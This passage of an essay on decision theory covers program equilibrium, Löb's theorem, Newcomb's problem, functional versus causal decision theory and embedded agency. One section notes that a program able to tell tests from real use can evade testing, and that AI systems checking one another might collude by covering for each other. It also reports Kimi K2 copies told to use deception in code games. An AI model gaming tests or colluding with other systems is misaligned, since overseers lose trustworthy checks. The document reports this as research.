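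Similarly, the gang's boss might order his men to demand money from every shop in town, whatever they learn about the owners. If he then goes abroad where nobody can reach him, Ada's resolution can't deter his men. If she keeps it, she loses 30 and the gang loses 20, so she would have done better to pay. But if the boss had known about her resolution before giving the order, the gang would have done better to leave her alone.

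Making each side's resolution depend on the other's can cause problems, even though it might seem safer. If one player resolves to do the same as the other, and the other resolves to do the opposite, they can't both succeed. If each resolves to copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and nothing determines which.

Nigel Howard avoided these problems by arranging strategies in levels, so that each responds only to strategies from a lower level. Peter Danielson instead treated players as computer programs that can read and run each other. The outcome then depends on how the two programs work, but some pairs get stuck in an endless loop.

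### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers games in which each player submits a program to choose an action, and each program can read the other's text. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, he suggests a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

If both players submit this program, the texts match and both programs cooperate, so each player gets 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the two programs are in equilibrium, although mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in work by McAfee from 1984 and by another Howard from 1988.

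When two copies of this program meet, neither ever runs the instruction to defect. If we deleted that instruction from both copies, they would cooperate with any program. They would still cooperate with each other, and each player would still get 2, but either player could then get 3 by submitting a program that defects. So the instruction gives each player a reason not to submit such a program, even though it is never run when the two copies meet.

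If we deleted the instruction from only one copy, the texts would no longer match, so the other copy would defect and the player with the shortened program would get 0. This is a causal effect of the instruction, but it doesn't depend on what the instruction is for, since adding a blank line to one copy would also make the other defect.

The program's threat is more secure than Ada's because everyone can read it and its author can't change her mind once it is running. Tennenholtz proves that programs can therefore support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Each player in a game can guarantee herself a certain payoff even if all the others try to keep it as low as possible. Any possible outcome that gives every player at least her guaranteed payoff is the result of some program equilibrium.

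In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. If players submit programs that can read each other, there is therefore an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, with average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. The first player gets no more than the guaranteed payoff, but can't do better by submitting another program. So even players who can read each other's programs still have to agree on which bargain to make.

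If the two players write programs for different bargains, the programs don't match and each punishes the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then get 1. The result could be much worse in Chicken. Two programs that swerve only when they meet an exact copy of themselves would crash if they differed by a single character.

### Cooperation without identical programs

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that programs like Tennenholtz's will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have therefore looked for programs that respond to what another program would do rather than to its exact text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical proofs for this purpose.

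*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses DupocBot, a program whose name is short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It looks for a proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only truths, no defector can exploit it.

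When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, the outcome is less obvious, since each copy will cooperate only if it can prove that the other will. The answer comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic. According to the theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S.

Let the statement be "both copies cooperate". If there were a short enough proof of this, both copies would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the way the programs are written. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove that both copies cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the copies will find such a proof if they search far enough, and so they cooperate.

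Another program, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when CupodBot and DupocBot meet with equal search limits, CupodBot cooperates and DupocBot defects. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot gives CupodBot, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

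### Partial transparency and language models

People and programs are seldom completely readable, so Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information about their opponents. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that chooses a different action but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players then defect.

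Ada's bluff raises the same problem. It saves her money if it convinces the gang, but if bluffing were easy, every shopkeeper would bluff and the gang would learn nothing from a defiant manner. The manner can go on protecting the shopkeepers who mean it only if it is harder for bluffers to produce.

Tests of a program's behaviour can fail for a similar reason. Duclaux and colleagues note that someone who knows which inputs the testers will use can change what the program does on every other input without the testers noticing. Testing is a deterrent only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real situation.

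They also simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas between programs from a fixed collection. More transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in simulated populations where more successful programs became more common. More cooperation isn't always good, because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another. If those systems cooperate by covering for each other, the people relying on the checks are worse off.

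Language models can write such programs as well as read them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the informative names in the code with meaningless ones, so it wasn't relying only on those names.

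However, this test provides little evidence about whether models understand threats. A program that always cooperates and one that retaliates against defection would both cooperate with such an opponent for ten rounds, so the correct answer is the same for both. Someone considering defection would need to know which one he was facing.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times. Between meetings, each copy saw the other's previous program and the results, and could rewrite its own program. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to use deception where it helped.

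All three types got their highest scores against the cooperative models. The deceptive and purely score-maximising models exploited them to some extent, but the deceptive models did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, the result depended on the game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive models could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the pure score-maximisers always took over.

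The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first meeting and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models shifted towards simple programs that responded to the opponent's earlier moves. Such programs can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading code, so cooperation in this experiment isn't clear evidence of Tennenholtz's mechanism. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study by Hutter, in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate.

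*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a more direct use of code-reading, in which language models approximately interpret each other's programs. This could make identical texts or formal proofs unnecessary, but a model that misread a program might cooperate with a defector or punish a cooperator.

Researchers could test whether an unused instruction affects a model's choice by showing the model one of two programs with identical records of past play. The programs would differ only in whether they would retaliate if someone defected, and nobody would have defected against either yet. If models defected more often against the program that wouldn't retaliate, the unused instruction would have made the difference.

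## Predictors and copies

Even if Ada's face revealed nothing, a gang might predict what she would do from how she had behaved in other disputes, or by running a working model of her mind. The prediction can match what she later does, even though her action comes too late to influence it. Decision theorists study this problem using cases in which someone rewards people for choices they have not yet made.

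### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969, you face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) suppose that 99% of her earlier predictions were right.

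| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more in either column. But people who take one box leave with $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for people who take both.

Suppose the predictor scanned your brain yesterday and ran a model of it. Your disposition to take one box or two affected the scan, and so affected the model's output, which led her to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. The same disposition will affect what you do today, so it is a common cause of your choice and the box's contents, just as air pressure is a common cause of the barometer's reading and the storm.

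By the intervention test, your disposition is a cause of the prediction, because a neurosurgeon who had changed your disposition before the scan would probably have changed what is in the opaque box. Your act isn't a cause, because if someone grabs your wrist today to keep you from taking the transparent box, the contents of the opaque one stay the same.

According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act can't influence. If *p* is your probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. So you should take both, whatever *p* is. Evidential decision theory, its main rival, uses ordinary conditional probabilities instead. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, so evidential decision theorists take one box.

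A causal decision theorist can still want to be disposed to take one box. If a pill would give you this disposition before the scan, taking it would cause your expected winnings to rise from $11,000 to $990,000. Once the predictor has left, the only effect of taking one box is to cost you $1,000. You can consistently want the disposition and reject the act, because they have different effects.

The toxin puzzle is similar, except that the billionaire pays for an intention and the predictor pays for what you would do. Victor, the building inspector, would pass a scan for an intention to refuse bribes, but wouldn't fool a good predictor.

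### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a case named after Derek Parfit, you are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you promise to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't make you pay, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

If you expect to keep your money once you are safe, that expectation shows in your face when you promise to pay, which causes the driver to leave without you. The payment comes after the ride, so it can't be a cause of the ride. If you know what you would do and the driver is equally good at spotting honest and dishonest promises, being someone who would pay costs you an average of $10,990, compared with $990,000 for being someone who wouldn't.

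Once you are in the city, however, paying only makes you $1,000 poorer. Causal decision theorists therefore keep the money. Evidential decision theorists keep it too, because paying gives no good news to someone who already knows she is safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, so you can see the million just as the hitchhiker can see the city, and the predictor fills the second box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind when you see the million.

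Gauthier's view of the toxin puzzle would favour paying the driver. If you keep your promise, you end up alive and $1,000 poorer, which is much better than if you had never been willing to promise sincerely.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a harder case. Omega, a perfectly honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

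½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

If the coin lands heads, you receive $10,000 because of the part of your policy that covers tails, which you never use. Your state of mind when Omega obtained its information about you affects Omega's prediction, which affects whether Omega pays you. This causal chain doesn't involve any payment in a world where the coin landed tails.

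If the coin lands tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off. By Gauthier's test you should refuse, since carrying out the policy leaves you worse off than if you had never had it. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory also imply that you should refuse. Updateless decision theory, which evaluates a policy without considering what you have since observed, implies that you should pay. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. But then paying today might affect what Omega predicts next time, so even a causal decision theorist could have a reason to pay.

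The case for paying seems stronger if we remove the gamble. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who always pays is certain to gain $9,900, and someone who always refuses gets nothing. Still, neither payment causes the $10,000 that follows it. A willingness to pay isn't always useful either, because another predictor might give $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. Which policy is better depends on how likely you are to meet each predictor.

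### Playing against an exact copy

In all these cases, a causal chain leads from your disposition to the reward. But suppose an engineer copies a deterministic program and puts the two copies in separate rooms, where they receive exactly the same information. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the previous section. Unlike the programs in a program equilibrium, neither copy reads the other's code or responds to it.

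A causal decision theorist holds the other copy's choice fixed, so defecting still looks better by 1 whatever the other copy does. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory instead. They think an agent should treat her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If the output is "cooperate", both copies cooperate and each gets 2. If it is "defect", both defect and each gets 1. So each copy should cooperate.

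The copies are subjunctively dependent, like Ada and the gang's working model of her, because they compute the same function. Similarly, if working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6,288 and 1,048, both display 7,336, though neither affects the other. Had the sum been different, both displays would have been different. If both calculators are also pink, their colours match only by coincidence. Had the one in Paris been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

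Causal dependence can be a special case of this relation. If a clerk copies down what the Paris calculator displays, her note depends causally on the display and subjunctively on the sum. But subjunctive dependence doesn't require a causal link, or even a common maker, since people and aliens could independently build machines that did the same sum.

A functional decision theorist treats Newcomb's predictor similarly. The predictor's model of you computes the same decision as you do, so if that decision were to take one box, the model would probably have predicted it.

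### The case for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that people who follow their theory do better. Such people take one box and usually get the million, and drivers rarely leave them in the desert. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call causal decision theory the academic standard but criticise it for doing badly in problems like Newcomb's.

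Evidential decision theorists take one box too, but Yudkowsky and Soares think they go wrong in another case. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential decision theorist who likes smoking might give it up because smoking would be bad news about her health, even though giving it up wouldn't help. A functional decision theorist smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on a prediction of her decision. Many philosophers had thought that anyone who takes one box must, to be consistent, also refuse to smoke.

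Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by considering what a causal decision theorist would commit to in advance. Before the predictor made a prediction, she would bind herself to take one box, since this could affect what the box contained. But she would not bind herself to give up smoking, since this would not affect whether she had the lesion. Their theory aims to give people the benefits of such commitments without having to make them. They also think a good theory of rationality should recommend its own use, whereas causal decision theory can recommend that people about to be scanned stop following it.

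Some versions of causal decision theory also have trouble with a case in which Death predicts whether you will spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in the predicted city. You are in Damascus, and going to Aleppo would cost $1,000. Whichever city you expect to choose, the other seems better. Suppose someone offers to sell you a truly random coin for $1, and using it would give you a 50% chance of avoiding Death. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a causal decision theorist would refuse. When she compares the cities, she treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so she calculates that one of them already gives her at least a 50% chance. A functional decision theorist would buy the coin because she accepts that Death will be in whichever city she chooses.

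Another of their cases is closer to Ada's. A blackmailer demands $1,000 to keep a secret that would cost you $1,000,000 if it came out, but she makes the demand only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose that, with probability *ε*, she wrongly predicts that someone who would refuse will pay. Someone who would refuse then loses $1,000,000*ε* on average, while someone who would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000. So refusing is the better policy if *ε* is below one in a thousand, and in that case a functional decision theorist refuses even after receiving the demand.

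Suppose the gang, instead of detecting Ada's resolution, predicts what she would do, and correctly predicts a call more than two thirds of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, functional decision theory then implies that she should call even when the gang has sent a man to her counter by mistake. A causal decision theorist in her place would pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to decisions over time. Someone choosing whether to skip the gym this week can reason that she will reach the same answer if the same problem comes up next week. This reasoning resembles the thought that made Marta go to bed, but it doesn't require today's choice to influence later ones.

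### Objections and replies

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the theory's advice in such cases is absurd. Suppose someone could ruin you by revealing a secret but wants only $1 to stay silent, and you are certain you will never be in a similar situation again. If the blackmailer is a very good predictor, functional decision theory can imply that you should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz replies that you have already received one and can't now change that. He admits that neither side can prove its view of this case from premises the other would accept.

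Schwarz also questions whether functional decision theorists do better. Among people who receive the demand, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse are ruined. Functional decision theorists do better only if we also count the demands they never receive. He thinks it makes sense to count these when asking what kind of agent an engineer should build, but this is a different question from what it is rational to do once a demand arrives. And if someone set out to punish followers of functional decision theory, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

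Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best if people can punish agents for following it. They claim only that theirs does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does or would do, and not on how she decides. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness, and Schwarz argues that there is no neutral one. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control.

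One commenter on Schwarz's post replied that with a perfect predictor, a functional decision theorist would never receive the blackmailer's demand, so the cases in which she does worse are impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant very reliable predictors, who sometimes make mistakes. He agreed that selfish functional decision theorists may often do better on average, but denied that doing better on average is the right test.

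In another reply, which a commenter quoted, the LessWrong user dxu says that the person who receives the demand may be a hypothetical person whom the blackmailer is considering in order to predict what the real one would do. Schwarz says he is sure that he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

The reply is more convincing if the blackmailer predicts what you will do by simulating you in so much detail that the simulated person has the same experiences as the real one. Then you couldn't be sure which you were, and if you were the simulated one, refusing would cause the blackmailer to leave the real one alone. Even a causal decision theorist would then have some reason to refuse, if they cared about the real person. But this reply doesn't apply to every predictor, since a driver who only glances at a hitchhiker's face doesn't simulate the hitchhiker.

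Schwarz next objects that functional decision theory takes into account far more than the effects of an agent's own disposition. Suppose you are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having the child, you would probably not exist. If you would rather exist and be miserable than not exist, the theory implies that you should have the child. Yet giving you a different disposition today would not have affected your father. The commenter who defended the theory against the blackmail case suspected that this case was inconsistent, because the same reasoning would have to apply to your grandfather and every ancestor before him. Schwarz replied that this case also allows for exceptions, and that he sees no sense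 in which functional decision theorists do better in it, even on average.

The theory also requires people to suppose things that are mathematically impossible. If a function outputs "cooperate", it could not have output "defect", any more than 6,288 and 1,048 could have added up to something else. Mathematicians reason from false assumptions when they assume there is a largest prime number and derive a contradiction. But Schwarz notes that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so by that method one could conclude both that the opaque box would be full and that it would be empty. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard this as a technical problem and point out that people can already think about how others' predictions would differ if they decided differently.

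Schwarz would also get people to refuse blackmail or cooperate with copies in another way, by changing what they care about. If someone would rather ruin a blackmailer than keep her own secret, causal decision theory implies that she should refuse to pay. Ada's wish to get the gang out of town could work the same way. This approach doesn't help with Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz would still take both boxes, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

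### Breaking a window

Yudkowsky and Soares describe causal and functional decision theory as two ways of working out what would happen if the agent decided differently. But counterfactual dependence is not the same as causation, and the philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that decision theorists should care about counterfactual dependence.

In one of Hedden's examples, you want a window broken and don't care who breaks it. Somebody else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, but the window would have broken anyway. Throwing takes effort and gains you nothing, so you shouldn't throw, as causal decision theory implies. Hedden concludes that the theory here departs from its own guiding idea, which was to choose acts that cause good results.

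Dependence can also occur without causation. In another of Hedden's examples, you want to go for a walk before dinner. Whether you get what you want depends on whether you go, but going for a walk doesn't cause itself.

Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that there are two kinds of causal relation. Your throw would be a cause of the window breaking, which matters when someone decides whether to blame you or make you pay for the damage. But *whether* you throw has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, and influence is what matters when you decide what to do. Gallow shows that almost all the founders of causal decision theory defined it using counterfactuals, and usually wrote of influence or control. In the case of the walk, their calculations include the value of the act itself as well as the value of what it influences.

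Gallow's argument doesn't make every counterfactual relevant to a decision. Suppose you faced a perfect predictor, took both boxes and found the opaque one empty. You might say, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and I would be rich." You might also say, "If I had taken one box, I would have got nothing, because it was empty." Gallow thinks many people can hear both as true. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which is the causal one.

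This reading still leaves some hard cases. Hedden imagines two bets that each pay $11 if the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that you take the first. The first bet costs $10 and the second costs $1. If the laws are deterministic, you gain $1 by taking the first bet and lose $1 by taking the second. Hedden thinks this is a problem for causal theories, because you have no causal control over the initial state or the laws.

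Gallow answers that the right bet depends on the dispute about determinism described earlier. Causal decision theorists who think the universe would have begun differently take the first bet. On Lewis's view, if you are actually going to take the second bet, switching to the first would lose you $10. Given these payoffs, the first bet is better only if you are more than about 82% confident that you will take it.

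### Changing the rule or changing the act

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to represent a disposition and an act separately. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph gives each variable a second node for the mechanism that determines how it responds to its causes. For a decision, this mechanism is the agent's decision rule, such as "pay the driver on reaching the city".

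In a causal graph of Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from your decision rule to your act. Another runs from your rule to the mechanism behind the prediction, which leads to the prediction and then to the money. Intervening on your act cuts the first arrow and leaves the prediction the same, while intervening on your rule changes both the act and the prediction.

Let *A* be the act, *R* the rule, *O* what the agent has observed and *U* her payoff. A causal decision theorist chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

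E[*U* | do(*A* = *a*), *O*]

where E stands for the expected value. A functional decision theorist chooses the rule *r* with the highest value of

E[*U* | do(*R* = *r*)]

The second formula leaves out *O*, and this omission matters for the hitchhiker. Given that she is already in the city, changing her rule can't improve her chance of a ride. If she ignores this observation and compares rules, she finds that a rule of paying usually saves her life.

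Experiments could in principle measure the effects of both kinds of intervention. Suppose researchers randomly assigned people to take one box or both, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. Those who took both would get about $1,000 more. If the researchers instead randomly gave people a one-box or two-box rule before the scan, those given the one-box rule would get about $979,000 more. These results wouldn't conflict, because the experiments would change different things.

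However, adding a node for the rule is not enough to make the copies cooperate. In a graph of physical causes, the shared program is a common cause of each copy's rule. If an engineer alters the rule in one room after the copying, the copy in the other room doesn't change. To get cooperation, MacDermott and colleagues need what they call a logical-causal model, in which intervening on the rule changes what the program does wherever it runs. They also consider updateless causal decision theory, which, like functional decision theory, compares rules, but uses the physical graph.

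| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless causal decision theorists take one box without attributing any unusual influence to their choice, since a rule can affect a scan in the ordinary way. So people can disagree about Newcomb's problem because they disagree about whether to evaluate the act or the rule, even if they agree about what causes what. In the case of the copies, they can also disagree about whether the relevant change to imagine is a change to the program everywhere. MacDermott and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how to discover the effects of such a change by observation or experiment, even in principle.

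The graphs also leave out when an intervention on the rule takes place. If a neurosurgeon changes the hitchhiker's rule in the desert, this changes both how the hitchhiker looks to the driver and what the hitchhiker does on arrival. If the surgeon waits until they reach the city, the change affects only whether the hitchhiker pays. Once in the city, the hitchhiker can count the ride as a benefit of her rule only by imagining that the rule had been different all along. A causal decision theorist can agree that this would have affected the driver and still deny that the hitchhiker can now bring it about.

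The graphs show that a disposition can cause a prediction when the later act does not, but they don't settle whether the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares think that paying is rational if the best rule is to pay. Schwarz would agree that an engineer might do well to build an agent that follows this rule, but he thinks that someone already in the city faces a different question.

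## Counterfactuals inside a decision procedure

If a man demanded money from Ada, she might think "If I pay, he'll be back next week" and "If I call the police, he'll break my windows". She could either pay or call the police, but not both. Her thought about the option she didn't take could still be among the causes of what she did.

### Could and would

Anything that chooses by comparing options needs a list of what it could do and an estimate of what would happen in each case. Pearl (2021) points out in *Causation and Decision Theory* that every account of rational behaviour presupposes knowledge of how the world would change if the agent acted differently. To maximise expected utility, for example, an agent has to work out what each option would lead to, though she will take only one.

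Suppose a chess program calculates that taking a bishop would lose its queen, stores that result in memory, and so moves its knight instead. If someone changed only the stored result to "taking the bishop wins a rook", the program would take the bishop. By the intervention test, the stored result is a cause of the knight's move, even though it is about a move the program never made. It would have had the same effect if it were wrong and taking the bishop was safe.

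So a counterfactual can be a cause in the sense that a stored sentence can be a cause. The program moved the knight because it had stored the entry "taking the bishop would lose the queen", not because of the fact itself, although in a good program the entry depends on the same rules and position that make it true.

It is harder to say what makes such an entry correct. *Decision theory*, a post on the website LessWrong, quotes an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Yesterday someone ate a piece of butter that nobody had ever heated. We want to say that the butter would have melted if heated to 150°F. But in elementary logic, any "if" statement with a false first part is true, so it is equally true that the butter would not have melted if heated to 150°F.

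A chess program avoids this difficulty by applying the rules of chess to each possible move, without predicting which move its own code will select. An agent that reasons about itself as part of the world may not be able to avoid it.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It has access to its own source code and to the code of its world, which pays it whatever it takes. It follows this procedure:

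- It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "If I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*".
- If it finds a proof of one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes $5.
- Otherwise it takes $10.

This looks harmless, because there seems to be no way to prove that taking $5 is better. Yet if the agent searches for long enough, it takes $5. Let *S* be the statement "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

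1. Suppose *S* is provable. Then the agent will find a proof and take $5.
2. It will get $5, so the first half of *S* is true.
3. It will not take $10, so in elementary logic the second half of *S* is true as well.
4. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
5. The agent's proof system can itself prove step 4, using the code of the agent and its world.
6. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this can also prove *S*.
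7. So the agent finds a proof of *S* and takes $5.

The reasoning behind Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *S*". Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can prove "if *L* is provable, then *S*". It can also check the proof of *L*, and so prove that *L* is provable. It can therefore prove *S*. We are assuming that the system can prove step 4, that *S* is true if it is provable. So if *L* is provable, then *S*. This conditional is equivalent to *L*, so we have proved *L*, using only steps that the system can carry out too. *L* is therefore provable, and *S* follows.

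The same theorem has a better result in Duclaux and colleagues' example, where it leads two copies of DupocBot to cooperate. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the theorem also causes a problem outside mathematical proof, in standard logics of knowledge and belief that allow sentences to refer to themselves. In such a logic, someone who knew that everything she knows is true could know any statement, including a contradiction. The paper proposes alternative logics that avoid this.

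The agent that takes $5 makes no logical mistake. "If I take $10, I get $0" is vacuously true because the agent doesn't take $10, just as "If the butter was heated, it didn't melt" is true of butter that was never heated. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. More thought wouldn't help the agent, because the statement is provable.

Finding the proof is an event in the machine that happens before the agent takes the bill, so the statement can lead to the choice without any cause acting backwards in time. The later choice makes the statement true only in the way that the weather makes a forecast true.

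The causal role of the proof is easier to see when someone else supplies it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof it is given. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent performs that action. Otherwise the agent tries to solve the decision problem itself. A malicious supplier can send a valid but spurious proof that makes the agent choose badly. If the supplier had sent nothing, the agent might have chosen well.

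Some agents that reason about their own code avoid this error. The procedure above is biased, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take $5. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, considers an agent that looks for a proof of what each action leads to, then takes the better one. It could prove from the code of its world that taking $10 gets $10. To go wrong, it would need to know something about the order of its search, such as that any proof of "$10 gets $0" would come before a proof of any other result. Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple case, but Demski and Garrabrant note that if the world is harder to analyse, the shortest proof may be spurious.

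### Uncertainty and experiment

One could try to solve the problem by making the agent unsure what it will do, so that it can use conditional probabilities instead of proofs. If the agent is certain it won't take $10, the probability of an outcome given that it does is undefined, but even slight doubt makes that probability defined.

The value an agent assigns to an action it doesn't take may be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. If it went right, the damage would probably have made it insane, which would have other bad consequences. So going right looks dangerous to the agent, and it keeps going left even if the right path is better.

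The agent could also try each action at random from time to time and learn from the results. But it would learn only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose a security guard's employer is an excellent judge of character. A single random theft might go unpunished because nobody could have foreseen it, but the employer would never have hired someone who regularly stole.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats the connection between an agent's actions and its evidence as an advantage. Its agents predict both their own actions and their observations, so what they learn about themselves also helps them predict others. This leads them to reason as evidential decision theorists do.

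### Cutting the action out

In Judea Pearl's method, the agent cuts the action off from its usual causes, sets the action to "take $10" in its causal model, and works out the effects. Nothing the agent can prove about its own choice affects the calculation, so it finds that it would get $10 and takes the bill.

To evaluate counterfactuals about its own actions, a decision procedure needs a model in which something counts as the action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that an accurate description of a machine contains many transistors and no single item called "the action". A model without the transistors may leave out something important, such as the fact that some choices would take enough computation to overheat the machine. *Decision theory* distinguishes three things that could be treated as the action: the agent's act, its inner workings and the output of its algorithm.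 Which one is used affects what the agent does in Newcomb's problem and when it plays against a copy of itself.

People who describe a decision problem have usually already separated the agent from its world. Demski and Garrabrant think that most of the difficulty lies in making this separation, and that an agent inside the world can't simply observe where to divide itself from the rest of it.

Ignoring the causes of an action can also waste information. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a casino in which a hidden factor affects both which slot machine a gambler feels like playing and how likely each machine is to pay. Suppose half the gamblers are drawn to each of two machines, and each machine pays 10% of the time to people drawn to it and 50% of the time to the others. Both machines pay 30% of the time on average, so the averages give a gambler no reason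 to prefer one. But she wins 10% of the time if she follows her inclination and 50% of the time if she plays the other machine.

The remedy is for her to notice which machine *x*′ she is drawn to and choose the machine *x* with the highest value of

E[*Y*(do(*X* = *x*)) | inclined to *x*′]

where *Y* is 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses. She will then play the other machine. Her inclination doesn't settle her on anything, so it isn't yet an intention, but it affects what she does by giving her information, and it causes her to do the opposite.

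### A rule that is never used

Vladimir Nesov suggested another remedy. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it won't take one of them. If it can, it takes that option at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* calls this playing chicken with the universe.

To see why the rule works, suppose the agent could prove that taking $10 gets $0. It can also prove from the code of its world that taking $10 gets $10. Together these proofs imply that it won't take $10. But if it proved that, the rule would make it take $10, so it would have proved something false. As long as its proof system proves only truths, this can't happen, and the agent never finds the spurious proof.

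The agent therefore never acts on the rule. But if we deleted the rule, the agent might find a spurious proof and take $5. So an instruction the agent never carries out can affect what it does, even if no other agent reads that instruction. This is because the agent reasons about its own code, and what it can prove depends on all the instructions in that code. Of the four routes by which a plan might matter, this is the closest to forethought.

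One drawback of the rule is that the model assumes an oracle that can determine whether any given statement is provable, which no ordinary computer can always do. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. He adds that an agent able to rewrite its code might delete the rule, and that the rule doesn't extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities.

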